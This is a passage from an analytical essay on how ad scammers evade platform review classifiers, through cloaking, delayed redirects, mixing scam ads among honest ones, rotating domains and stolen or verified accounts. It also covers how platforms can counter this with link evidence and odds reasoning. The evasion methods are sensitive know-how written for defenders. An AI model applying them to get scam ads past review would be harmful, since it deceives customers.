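Cloaking keeps the deceptive page from the classifier. A cloaked website tries to distinguish reviewers from customers, for instance by their network addresses or devices, and shows reviewers a harmless page. The classifier may label that page correctly, but adversarial training and the ability to read small print don't help it catch the scam, because it never receives the page that deceives people. Scammers therefore don't have to make the scam less persuasive to pass review.

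A redirect after the page loads can have a similar effect. *ScamWorld* (2026), which tests AI shopping agents on 363 rebuilt scam websites, opens with a top sponsored result on Google that led to a fake store for the supermarket chain ALDI. The landing page redirected visitors to another domain after about a second, so a reviewer that recorded only the first page would have missed the second. Google's reviewer may have made this mistake, or it may have reached the final page and approved it. Google had other evidence against the store, since its AI-written search summary stated that ALDI didn't sell the product, a television on wheels.

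Such tricks make impersonating a brand more useful to scammers. Komando (2026), in *You tapped an ad for Disney+ and landed in a casino*, reports that the security company NordVPN found ads using more than 400 real brands to lure people to unlicensed casinos. A classifier can detect the mismatch between an airline's logo and a casino only if it reaches the casino's website.

The platform can have reviewers visit an advertiser's site through ordinary home connections and phones, at unpredictable times before and after approval. Repeating the visit from the platform's own network isn't enough, because a site that recognizes the network will show the harmless page every time. Differences between visits don't prove fraud, since honest shops also change their pages by country, language and device. A check on the customer's own device, like King and colleagues' browser extension, examines the page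 the customer actually receives. Outside researchers can also search Google as customers do. Dekker (2025), in *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads*, searched for brand names to look for impersonation in Google's ads.

Scammers can also mix deceptive material with harmless material. Within one ad, this works like the added text that misled the disaster classifier. Scammers can also do it across an account. If an account has 48 honest ads with scores of 2% and two scam ads with scores of 90%, its average score is 5.5%, and a platform that judged accounts by their average would not flag it. Judging each account by its worst ad would catch it, but would be unfair to large advertisers. With a false positive rate of 1% per ad and independent errors, an honest advertiser with 100 ads would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

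The AdLens data may contain a real case of mixing. One advertiser ran 90 of the flagged ads and had more than a billion impressions across all its ads. All the flagged scareware and false-claim ads together had only about 106 million. If these figures cover the same countries, roughly 90% or more of this advertiser's impressions came from ads that AdLens didn't flag. The unflagged ads weren't necessarily honest, but to a platform, an account like this would look very different from one that ran only virus warnings.

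### What a new picture leaves unchanged

A scammer can replace an ad's picture in seconds, but can't quickly replace an account that has two years of ordinary activity without buying or stealing another. Accounts run by the same people may share a payment card, a phone number or a domain, and changing the creative doesn't remove these links. Face matching has a similar advantage, but only for ads that show a protected public figure.

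Google lists account age, behavior and campaign patterns among the signals its models use. Rodriguez (2025), in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI*, adds that Google looks for signs such as illegitimate payment information during account setup, when there may not yet be an ad to disguise.

Links matter most when scammers run many versions of the same offer. Research featured by the Social Science Research Council started from 390 products sold in the EU with unfounded medical claims, such as curing diabetes. Health authorities had flagged 20% of them as illegal or dangerous. The research found 350,549 Facebook ads for products on the list, launched between 2023 and 2026, or about 900 per product. The ads' total EU reach was almost 878 million, or about 2,500 per ad. That total is nearly twice the EU's population, so it must count many people more than once. Blocking a product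 or its sellers could stop hundreds of ads, whereas removing a single ad accomplishes very little.

The same researchers found only 2,073 Google ads for these products. This doesn't establish that Google is better at stopping these ads, because the sellers may prefer Facebook and the two companies' archives may not be equally easy to search.

Evidence from links can outweigh a successful disguise. Suppose a scammer has got an ad's score down to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, which is below Meta's threshold. The platform then learns that the ad leads to a domain used by a confirmed scam. If such a link is 50 times as common among fraudulent ads as among honest ones, and independent of the evidence in the creative, the odds become

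$$9 \times 50 = 450 \text{ to } 1$$

or a probability of 99.8%. To get back under 95%, the scammer would have to make the creative look so harmless that it scored below about 28% on its own. The factor of 50 is invented, but a link to a known malware domain could easily be worth that much. Google's removal of one of 42 ads for such a domain suggests that its handling of user reports made little use of this kind of evidence.

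### Borrowed identities

Accounts and domains are harder to fake than pictures, but scammers can evade checks on both. Ritik Roongta, one of the AdLens researchers, told Help Net Security that operators register their domains through many different companies and rotate them often. A list of blocked domains therefore needs constant updating. Because a new domain costs a few dollars, blocking is more effective if the platform can also link the new domain to the old account, or the new account to the old payment details.

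TechNadu's *Cybercriminals Impersonate Google Ads in Promoted Results to Exploit Advertiser Accounts* describes ads that impersonated Google Ads and sent advertisers to fake login pages. The thieves sold the stolen accounts or used them for further fraud. A stolen account keeps its real owner's age, payment history and verified identity, so a classifier that has learned to rely on those features will rate the thief's ads as credible. A sudden change in what the account sells or where its ads lead is better evidence than its history.

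Identity checks have the same weakness. *Here is another reason why you should never click on ads* (Brinkmann, 2024) describes an ad for a fake version of Google Authenticator, an app that generates login codes. The ad displayed Google's official web address, and Google had verified the advertiser's identity, but the download contained malware. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, 98% of the ads that people in Australia saw in 2025 came from verified advertisers. When nearly all ads come from verified advertisers, verification is weak evidence that an ad is honest. If 90% of the scam ads seen there also came from verified advertisers, a verified advertiser's ad would be only about 8% less likely than the average ad to be a scam. Verification could still help Google keep banned advertisers from returning, or help the police find them.

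Deceptive pages can also be hosted on reputable domains. In *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console*, Rijo (2026) reports that a Google ad led to a fake Google Cloud login page. The page was on sites.google.com, where Google hosts pages for its users, so it would have passed a domain reputation check. Blocking the whole domain would have removed many legitimate pages. But the fake page sent people's login details to a different domain, registered only that August, which a reviewer could have found by following the login process.
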